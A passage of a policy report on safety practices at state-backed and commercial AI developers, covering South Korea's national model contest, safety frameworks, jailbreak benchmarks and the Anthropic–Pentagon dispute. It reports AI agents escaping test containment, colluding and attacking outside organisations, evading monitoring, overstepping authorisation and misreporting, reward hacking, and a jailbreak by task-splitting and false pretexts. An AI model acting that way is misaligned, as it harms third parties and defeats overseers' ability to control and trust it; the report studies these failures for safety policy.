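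The experts may also have given some credit for safety. Their published criteria were strategy and technology, achievements and plans, and wider impact, but The Korea Times reported that, according to the ministry, LG's model had won praise for reliability and risk management. Any reward for this was small, since LG's expert score was only 0.2 points higher than SK Telecom's.

The ministry was much stricter about independence from foreign technology. Teams had to meet a minimum standard whatever their score, and in the first round the experts checked technical reports and training logs for compliance. Naver Cloud lost its place for failing this standard, despite a passing score. The rules for the first two rounds don't appear to have included a similar minimum for safety. Such a minimum would have given every team a strong reason not to skimp on safety, and the experts already had access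 to the sort of records needed to enforce it.

The kind of safety being tested matters as well as the number of points it earns. The NIA test assesses safety and reliability in the context of Korean language and culture. Tests like this generally look at a model's answers, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or avoids abuse, which is sensible for a public chatbot. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, or would escape a test environment, is a separate question. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's latest model, separately assesses biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities. Korean teams may have done similar work independently, which their technical reports might show, but nothing in the published scoring suggests that a team would have lost points for leaving it out.

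#### What the contest does to the teams

Each of the three surviving teams gets computing support worth about 40 billion won. *논란 이어진 ‘국대 AI’ 판 바꾼다…탈락 기업의 낙인효과만 남을까* (조 and 민, 2026) reports that eliminated companies lose that support and acquire a stigma, and that their share prices have fallen sharply. In a contest where 3.2 points separated staying from leaving, a team with a spare week would have improved its chances more by working on its user website than by testing for dangerous capabilities.

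The teams are moving fast. In November LG released K-EXAONE 2.5 and said its own analysis showed a gain of more than 70% across 24 benchmarks in eight weeks. It wants a model with frontier-level performance by January, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). The ministry expects to pick its two finalists in February. But speed is weak evidence of carelessness, and American companies outside any government contest also release new models every few months.

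Government budgets also create deadlines. In January the ministry told the three surviving teams to start the next round at once instead of waiting for a fourth, because the chips it was renting would otherwise have sat idle. But its timetable has been fairly flexible. It planned to finish the second evaluation in June or July and announced the result on 18 August. It also planned to choose the finalists by the end of 2026, and The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) now gives February. If the ministry accepts delays of a month or two, it could presumably allow a team some extra time for safety testing, though it is unknown whether any team has asked.

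Companies can also decline to take part, which limits how much pressure the ministry can put on them. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao declined to compete for the place that reopened in January. According to an industry insider cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), many companies saw limited returns for the risk. The ministry would have more power over a state institute with no other source of money.

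Outsiders scrutinised the contest closely. Journalists followed every round, an eliminated startup got the scores published, and members of parliament questioned the minister about the new frontier programme until he conceded that some planning meetings had no minutes. But the controversies were about whether the models were original, the rules treated teams equally and the scoring was fair. The ministry responded to these complaints, and would probably have responded to complaints about safety if enough people had made them.

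The third round gives the ministry another chance to add a minimum standard for safety. 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*, reported that officials were still discussing the criteria with the competing companies in October. But a ministry that also wants the contest to succeed may not want to fail a finalist.

### Commercial labs in 2026

The leading American labs both gave in to competitive pressure and resisted it in 2026. In February Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is about the clearest evidence that competition weakens safety commitments.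 A reasonable defence of the change is that a careful lab that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But a government with a hostile rival could make the same defence, so the episode does little to show that state labs would keep such a pledge for longer.

#### The rogue-agent incidents

In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

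Two leading labs had run dangerous tests without adequate containment. Haste may have been the reason, but people also misconfigure things when they aren't in a hurry, and no published account establishes how much commercial pressure contributed. Hugging Face made the July attack public on the 16th, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A company harmed by another company's systems has good reason to complain, whereas a secret state programme might harm only other parts of the same state, and officials could keep that quiet.

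#### Pauses and a cancelled release

In August, Miranda (2026) reported in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks over the summer. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. The company cut off internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

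These were real sacrifices for a company in a close race, but the pauses were short and came after things had gone wrong. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

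GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of restraint, because OpenAI did not put the next launch first. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI called off the release after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later. By then, Anthropic was days from its stock-market debut and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

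Customers would have noticed this fault, however. OpenAI told reporters that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. Businesses don't want to pay for an agent that oversteps its instructions and then misreports it, so commercial and safety interests largely coincided here. They coincide much less when the danger falls on people other than the customer. For example, a bank that uses a model for its spreadsheets loses nothing if the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen.

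Companies in the same market differ widely in how safely their models behave. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, measures how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google did best, however, at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. All these companies need revenue, so a company's own priorities and skill probably matter at least as much as whether it has to make money.

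### Evidence from reactors and the space shuttle

Other dangerous industries have longer records than AI. The economist Catherine Hausman studied nuclear power in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's roughly one hundred power reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. The utilities had charged regulated prices, so they had little to gain from running a plant better. The new owners could keep what they saved, and some policymakers feared that they would cut spending on safety.

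Hausman compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at those that weren't, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' radiation exposure. She found no sign that safety worsened after the sales and some signs that it improved, even though the plants generated more electricity.

One likely reason is that a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly stops earning money. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra was similar, since a fault that worried safety staff would also have annoyed customers. The study is good evidence that a stronger profit motive does not always make dangerous technology less safe.

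Hausman's finding carries over to state-backed AI only in part. Most of the utilities were private companies themselves, so Hausman compared weaker and stronger profit motives rather than state and private ownership. Both sets of reactors also had the same regulator, which stationed inspectors at every plant and could shut any plant down. No AI lab has comparable oversight. Finally, serious reactor accidents are so rare that the study had to rely on everyday faults, which may not track the risk of a catastrophe.

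The space shuttle program is a better example of how political deadlines affect safety. NASA had no investors to please, but it had overspent on the International Space Station. To win back the confidence of the White House and Congress, it promised to reach a construction milestone by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up, killing seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the deadline had influenced managers as they decided how seriously to take the foam that kept breaking off during launches.

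This investigation shows that a lab without shareholders can still be under pressure to hurry, though it covered only one disaster and so can't show how often agencies work to such deadlines without harm. Congress and the White House were watching NASA's costs and schedule closely, which made managers more anxious about the date. Scrutiny of South Korea's ministry is similarly lopsided, with a great deal of attention to fairness and performance and very little to safety.

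### Missing evidence on AI labs

Nobody has studied AI labs the way Hausman studied reactors. Such a study would need to measure safety the same way at state-backed and commercial labs, ideally before and after a change in their funding. Useful measures would include the share of computing power used for safety testing, the time between the end of training and release, and the number of launches a lab delayed because of a failed test. Labs seldom publish any of these.

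A researcher could run a small version of the study in South Korea by comparing how safety work changed at the companies that have left the contest (Naver Cloud, NC AI and Motif) and at those that remain (LG, SK Telecom and Upstage). Six companies are too few for firm conclusions, and the ministry didn't choose the losers at random, but the comparison would still be better than arguing from incentives alone. Gray Swan's tests could provide one measure, though the results iAfrica has reported so far are for American and Chinese models.

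For now, comparing labs by their number of known incidents would be misleading. The public knows about OpenAI's failures because a victim came forward, outside evaluators investigated, and the company reviewed its models' activity and informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised behaviour. A state-backed lab with no reported incidents might be more careful than OpenAI, but it might also have models too weak to break out of containment, or nobody checking whether they have broken out.

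## Safety frameworks, documentation and red-teaming at state-backed developers

Outsiders seldom see how an AI developer deals with danger, so they rely mostly on two kinds of document. A safety framework sets out which safeguards the developer promises to use once a future model becomes dangerous. A technical report describes a finished model and any safety tests the developer chose to run on it. South Korean developers publish detailed technical reports, but the safety tests in them mostly check whether a model gives offensive or harmful answers. The reports contain much less about whether it could help cause a catastrophe.

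### What a framework needs

A safety framework binds a developer only if other people could tell when the developer had broken it. It therefore needs a threshold of danger, a test for whether a model has reached it, the safeguards the developer must then have in place, and someone with the authority to stop a release.

For biological weapons, a model might cross the threshold if it enables an untrained person to make a pathogen. To test for this, the developer could compare novices who use the model with novices who use only a search engine. If the first group does much better, the developer would have to show that skilled testers can't get past the model's refusals and that thieves can't easily copy its weights. If it can't, a named official would hold the model back.

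Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call the first measurement a key risk indicator and the second a key control indicator. Once the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must pass a matching one, or the developer pauses. They also want developers to state the most risk they would accept, as a probability and severity of harm. Outsiders need that figure to judge whether the thresholds are set at the right level.

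The wording of a threshold can determine whether it ever applies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares how five companies define dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI refers to "novice actors" and Amazon to a "non-subject matter expert". Only Amazon explicitly considers whether the help is reliable. Meta compares the model with a baseline of textbooks, the internet and existing AI.

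Meta's baseline would suit a national developer that trails the leaders. If the baseline includes existing AI, a model that is worse than its rivals adds no risk by definition, so its developer never reaches the threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards slip across the industry.

### Which state-backed developers have one

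At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Four signatories had close ties to national AI efforts: Naver, Mistral, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group in which a state fund has invested.

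In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, agreeing to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Naver published its framework in June 2024 and G42 followed in February 2025. Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute missed the deadline. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, which lead the three teams left in South Korea's contest to build a national AI model, were not among the sixteen signatories.

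Even published frameworks can have large gaps. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Cohere, which has had financial support from the Canadian government, came last with 8%. The standard is demanding, since a framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would score only 54%. The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it has written.

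The frameworks are especially weak on who can stop a release. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. That puts G42 joint second of the twelve companies, ahead of most American ones, but this reflects their low scores more than the strength of G42's framework. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. In a state-backed lab, the person in charge of risk would need enough independence to oppose a release that a minister wants, as well as one that the chief executive wants.

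Some governments have begun to give these promises legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Developers can comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral has signed the code, so European officials may be able to read commitments from Mistral that the public can't.

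### Harmful answers and dangerous abilities

A content-safety test, like the safety part of South Korea's contest, checks a model's answers for insults, bias, broken taboos and the like, while a dangerous-capability evaluation checks what the model could do or help someone to do. A model can pass a content-safety test and still be dangerous. If it refuses 99 of 100 requests for help with a pathogen, the refusal rate does not measure how useful the hundredth answer would be.

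KT, a South Korean telecom company that is not leading a team in the government's contest, sorts AI risks into eleven categories in its *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025). One category, "weaponization", covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. KT groups it with copyright and privacy and tests it the same way, by checking whether the model gives a harmful response, but not whether the response would work. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), which describes the model KT tested, defines safety as social and ethical responsibility, including harmlessness, less bias and privacy protection.

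SK Telecom's safety training has a similar focus. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers collected harmful requests in English and Korean, along with harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. They matched each request to one of 50 sets of safety rules, and another model wrote a reasoned answer that followed those rules. A final check caught answers that still contained dangerous instructions or refused without good reason. This trains the model to answer carefully, but it doesn't measure how much the model knows about making weapons.

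LG built K-EXAONE with computing resources from the government programme. The main text of *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) lists two safety tests: WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful prompts, and KGC-Safety, which LG wrote to cover Korean sensitivities and global ethical standards. By contrast, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, has separate sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, as well as sections on tests by two outside companies, Gray Swan and Irregular.

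| Model | Safety tests listed | Who ran them | Not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE, January 2026 | WildJailbreak, KGC-Safety | LG | Weapons, hacking or loss-of-control evaluations |
| K-EXAONE 2.0, August 2026 | KGC-Safety, ROK-Fortress | LG | The same, and WildJailbreak |
| Mi:dm 2.0, 2025 | Harmful prompts, needless refusals, bias, red-teaming | KT | Tests of whether harmful answers would work |
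| Beam, November 2026 | Biological, chemical, cyber, loss of control, prompt injection, child safety | Its developer, Gray Swan, Irregular and others | |

The second row comes from the model's download page, which may not list every test LG ran. The Korean developers may also have tested for dangerous capabilities privately. But a developer that found its model harmless would have good reason to publish the result, and one that found it dangerous should explain what it did next.

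### Refusals in sovereign models

Refusals still matter because they are often the main obstacle to a stranger using a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared refusals across countries. They counted models from South Korea, Thailand and Sweden as sovereign, and also Mistral's and Alibaba's, which is a looser definition than the one used here.

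The researchers wrote ten harmful requests, two on each of five topics: crime, exploitation or abuse, hate speech, self-harm, and sensitive history. They first put each request to the models directly, then rewrote it in 75 ways designed to get around a model's refusals (jailbreaking). The rewritten requests gave 750 answers per model.

| Model | Developer | Harmful answers to 10 direct requests | Harmful answers to 750 disguised requests |
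|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Meta, US | 1 | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Meta, US | 0 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba, China | 0 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | SCBX, Thailand | 1 | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG, South Korea | 1 | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | Mistral, France | 2 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-70B | Alibaba, China | 0 | 61.5% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | AI Sweden, Sweden | 5 | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral, France | 2 | 73.6% |

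The most informative comparison is between Llama3-8B and the two models that Thai and Swedish developers built from it. Jailbreaks worked more than twice as often on the Thai model as on Llama, and four and a half times as often on the Swedish one, which also answered half of the harmful requests made without a jailbreak. Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to, so the developers of TAIDE and SEA-LION, who also built on Llama, had the same reason to check whether their models still refused harmful requests.

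The Thai and Swedish developers don't seem to have gained much in return, at least in local knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about Thailand, the Thai model scored 46% and the original Llama 47%. On questions about Norway, the Swedish model scored 61% and Llama 62%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much more capable model, scored 73% on the Thailand questions and 95% on the Norway questions.

The study is weaker evidence about sovereign models in general. GPT-4o is missing from the safety results, so Meta's models are the only non-sovereign ones there, and Meta may simply have trained its models to refuse more. Alibaba's larger model also did much worse than its smaller one, a difference that the developer's nationality can't explain.

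The sample is also small. Each model's 750 answers come from only ten requests, so a model that handles two of them badly could look up to 20 percentage points worse than an otherwise identical model. Chae and colleagues used only one family of attacks, and acknowledge that other methods might change the ranking. Most importantly, the study did not measure dangerous capabilities, and a model that readily explains how to forge an identity card may be unable to provide useful information about pathogens.

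### Developers that write their own tests

KT tested its own Mi:dm 2.0 against two LG models and a Llama model. Its red team, which tried to make the models misbehave, used about 30,000 prompts and 38 jailbreaking methods. About 95% of the prompts were in Korean, which fills a gap because many public safety tests are in English.

| Test | Mi:dm 2.0, KT | EXAONE 3.5 32B, LG | EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, LG | Llama 3.1 8B, Meta |
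|---|---|---|---|---|
| KT's red team: attacks that succeeded (lower is better) | 36.7% | 40.2% | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| KT's harmful prompts: safe answers | 92.4% | 88.6% | 81.5% | 73.5% |
| KT's harmless prompts: answered without needless refusal | 86.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public trustworthiness benchmark | 83.6 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 72.9 |
| Public test of Korean social bias | 81.4 | 90.0 | 79.7 | 49.3 |

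KT's model came first on two of KT's own three tests and second on both public tests. It came last on KT's third test because it refused some harmless requests, while the other models refused none. KT describes this as a trade-off for the model's caution with harmful requests. KT also questioned the scoring of the public trustworthiness benchmark, which counts some neutral answers as wrong, and reported that its model gave unsafe answers only 2.4% of the time when those neutral answers were excluded. The criticism may be fair, but KT recalculated the result only for its own model.

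A company that writes its own test usually knows which failures it has already trained its model to avoid, so KT's test may favor its own model even if KT did not rig it. KT had several people rate each answer to its harmful prompts independently and repeated the ratings if they disagreed too much, but agreement among raters can't correct for that advantage. The test was still hard enough that more than a third of the attacks worked on KT's model. KT's model is also about a third of the size of the LG model that beat it, which may explain part of the difference between them.

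KT acknowledges in its report that companies sometimes give responsible AI a lower priority to improve performance or meet a deadline. South Korea's contest could add to this pressure, which KT has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

K-EXAONE shows the same pattern. It scored 96.1 on LG's own KGC-Safety, ahead of the four other models compared, but 89.9 on the public WildJailbreak, well behind OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at 98.2. Asia Business Daily reported in *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally* that LG's in-house AI ethics committee verified the model's safety.

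LG AI Research's *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*, the download page for the next model, reports that the first K-EXAONE scored 60.9 on ROK-Fortress, which LG AI Research describes as a test of safety in geopolitically sensitive contexts. That is 35 points below the model's score on KGC-Safety, LG's own test. Anyone who relied on KGC-Safety in January would have thought the model considerably safer than its ROK-Fortress score suggested in August.

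LG deserves credit for publishing that number and for improving on it with K-EXAONE 2.0, which scored 89.5. That model also scored 99.8 on KGC-Safety, so that test can detect almost no further progress. LG would learn more from a test that someone else wrote and that its models still fail.

### American tests of Chinese models

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, did this with several DeepSeek models and published the results in September 2025. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested for comparison. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built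 on the American models.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in persuading other countries to buy American AI, and the commerce secretary presented the findings as proof of American dominance. But others can download the same models and repeat the tests, so CAISI risked embarrassment if it exaggerated. LG, which competes with both American and Chinese developers, got results that point the same way. Its report gives DeepSeek V3.2 a score of 79.1 on WildJailbreak, about 19 points below OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

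DeepSeek is not a national effort as defined here, but CAISI's method would work equally well on K-EXAONE or the UAE's Falcon. Others can therefore test any model whose weights a national developer publishes, so the developer would do better to find the faults first.

### When a trailing model needs testing

Developers behind the frontier have a reasonable excuse for doing less safety work. Dangerous-capability evaluations need scarce specialists, and a weak model adds little risk when a stronger one is free to download. In LG's own published results, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is also open-weight, beat LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 on all but one of the capability tests and scored only 47.6 on ROK-Fortress. A criminal choosing between the two would probably pick DeepSeek's model, which is more capable and seems to refuse less often.

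But this excuse weakens as the model improves, even if the gap to the leaders stays the same. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 is a useful marker because it was an early case in which a leading developer was no longer confident that its model was safe without such safeguards.

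Anthropic reported at the time that Opus 4 scored 79.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. K-EXAONE scored 79.1% and 49.4% on the same tests in January 2026, and K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 82.2% and 68.2% in August. LG had drawn level with Opus 4 on science questions after about eight months, and had nearly done so on software after fifteen.

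These comparisons are rough. The companies ran the tests under different conditions, and a model that answers exam questions well may be little help in a laboratory. Anthropic was also being cautious and had not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous. But LG can no longer infer from general scores alone that its model is harmless. A sensible rule would require a developer to test for a dangerous capability once its model matches the general scores of the weakest model in which a leading developer could not rule that capability out. Under that rule, lower general scores would excuse a developer from testing for roughly a year after the leader's decision. For LG, that excuse ran out in 2026, at least for biology and chemistry.

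Rules based on training compute would not have caught this. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. K-EXAONE's training took 1.52 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth of that. K-EXAONE 2.0 started from the first model's weights and has 37 billion active parameters, so by the usual rule of thumb LG would have had to train it on about 38 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold, compared with the 11 trillion used for the first model. LG's download page does not give the total for K-EXAONE 2.0, but the model could well be below the threshold while matching Opus 4 on science questions.

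Testing might still show that K-EXAONE 2.0 adds little to the risk of misuse, given what people can already download. But LG can't know this without testing, because a model that is behind on average may be ahead in one dangerous subject. The comparison with DeepSeek is also irrelevant to accidents, since an agent can damage a ministry's computer systems whether or not a better model exists elsewhere.

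Some developers will need to be ready sooner than the year's delay suggests. LG, for example, wants a model with frontier-level performance by January. If it waits until then to recruit biologists and hackers as testers, it will probably release the model before they finish. It could start now with written tests of biology and hacking knowledge, which cost relatively little, and pay for trials with novices only if the scores are high.

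## Misuse safeguards when a state runs its own model

Refusal training is one of several safeguards against misuse, and most of the others depend on who hosts the model. A commercial provider usually runs the model itself and can see what customers ask of it. A ministry, army or state company that hosts a model on its own machines keeps those requests private from the provider. This helps a government protect its secrets, but the provider can no longer spot criminals and spies among the users, and it has much less power to refuse the state itself.

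### What survives when the state is the host

| Safeguard | What a commercial provider does | When the state hosts the model | Who has to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Forbids some uses by contract | Survives on paper if there is an outside supplier, otherwise disappears | Legislators, or the ministry in its own rules |
| Customer checks | Finds out who is signing up and turns some people away | Disappear | The office that vets staff and issues logins |
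| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | Survives in the weights until someone trains it away | The developer |
| Input and output filters | Runs separate programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them | Disappear unless the host installs them | The host's engineers |
| Account monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns across many requests | Disappears | A security team that can read the logs |
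| Bans | Closes accounts | Disappear | An official with the authority to cut off colleagues |
| Public threat reports | Publishes what it has caught | Disappear | An inspector with the right to publish |

Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so a state that runs the model itself gets that training too, but it is fragile, as the Swedish model built on Llama showed. Officials may also have good reasons to weaken it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. A state developer would get the same complaints from its own ministries, and might find it simplest to remove the refusals for everyone.

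Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security agencies, is a well-documented example of a supplier's model running on a government's systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's remaining safeguards there. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans, and it couldn't directly see how the military used the model, alter the model or switch it off.

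Anthropic therefore relied mostly on the government's contractual promise not to misuse its model. A state that builds its own model doesn't have to make that promise to any outside party.

By contrast, a state-backed developer that offers its model to the public from its own servers can see its customers' requests, so it can have all seven safeguards if it builds them and hires people to run them.

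### Catching criminals and spies

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had first noticed two months earlier by monitoring accounts. It concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a handful of decision points in each intrusion.

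The hackers got past Claude's refusals by splitting the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless and by claiming to be testing defences for a security company. This would have been hard to detect with a filter that judges one request at a time, but the pattern across many requests exposed them. Over ten days Anthropic banned their accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

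This account comes from Anthropic, which benefits from looking vigilant, and the company acted too late to prevent a few of the intrusions. Even so, the case is a good example of monitoring, bans and a public report working after refusals had failed.

If the same group had used a model on its own government's computers, only people on the attackers' side could have seen the requests. As national models improve, they could weaken protection against espionage, because state hackers would have less need for a foreign provider that might be watching. The group presumably used Claude in 2025 because it was better at the work than any model they could run privately. Downloadable models already offer the same privacy, so the added risk from a national model again depends on whether it is better at hacking than they are.

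The loss matters less for a model that only a ministry's staff can use. Few of them will be criminals, so the main worries are stolen logins and corrupt insiders, such as a police officer who sells searches to a gang. The state can also get a warrant and arrest someone, while a company like Anthropic can only close the account and tell the police. But somebody in the government still has to read the logs, and that person may be reluctant to report a powerful department.

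### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also object to what the state itself wants to do. The most important test so far began in autumn 2025, when the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

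Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to surveillance because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Improving the model could resolve the first objection, but it would strengthen the second.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

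Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), this label is normally for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive it publicly.

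#### Two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military supply-chain law | Section 4713, which covers federal procurement generally |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
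| Main reasoning | The law is about covert sabotage, and the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it | Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would block authorised work |

The courts disagreed less than the results suggest. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the second law doesn't require a bad motive. Much of the case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate" in that law. The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, so a supplier can be a risk because of restrictions it openly builds into its product.

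Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading would be much better for safety, because under the majority's reading the Pentagon could treat almost any refusal training as a supply-chain risk if it interfered with work that officials considered necessary.

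It is also doubtful how far Anthropic had built its limits into the model. In the California case, nobody disputed that the usage policy for Claude Gov was purely contractual. Commercial models don't reliably refuse military work either. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that a November test by the evaluation company Vals AI found that most leading models would mark targets in battlefield images.

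#### The other suppliers

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that by early May the Pentagon had reached agreements with seven AI companies, not including Anthropic, to use their models on classified networks. One supplier's refusal can't stop a government from doing something if another supplier will help.

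But OpenAI says that its contracts with the Pentagon contain similar limits. They rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is odd that the Pentagon would accept these terms after blacklisting Anthropic for insisting on two of them. Perhaps OpenAI leaves more of the interpretation to the government. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. Or perhaps the Pentagon objected mainly to Anthropic's public criticism, which is close to what Lin found.

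#### Where the dispute stands

The Washington designation was still in force in late November 2026. It barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not from the rest of the government. The military found Claude hard to give up and used it in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the migration was nearly complete.

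On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

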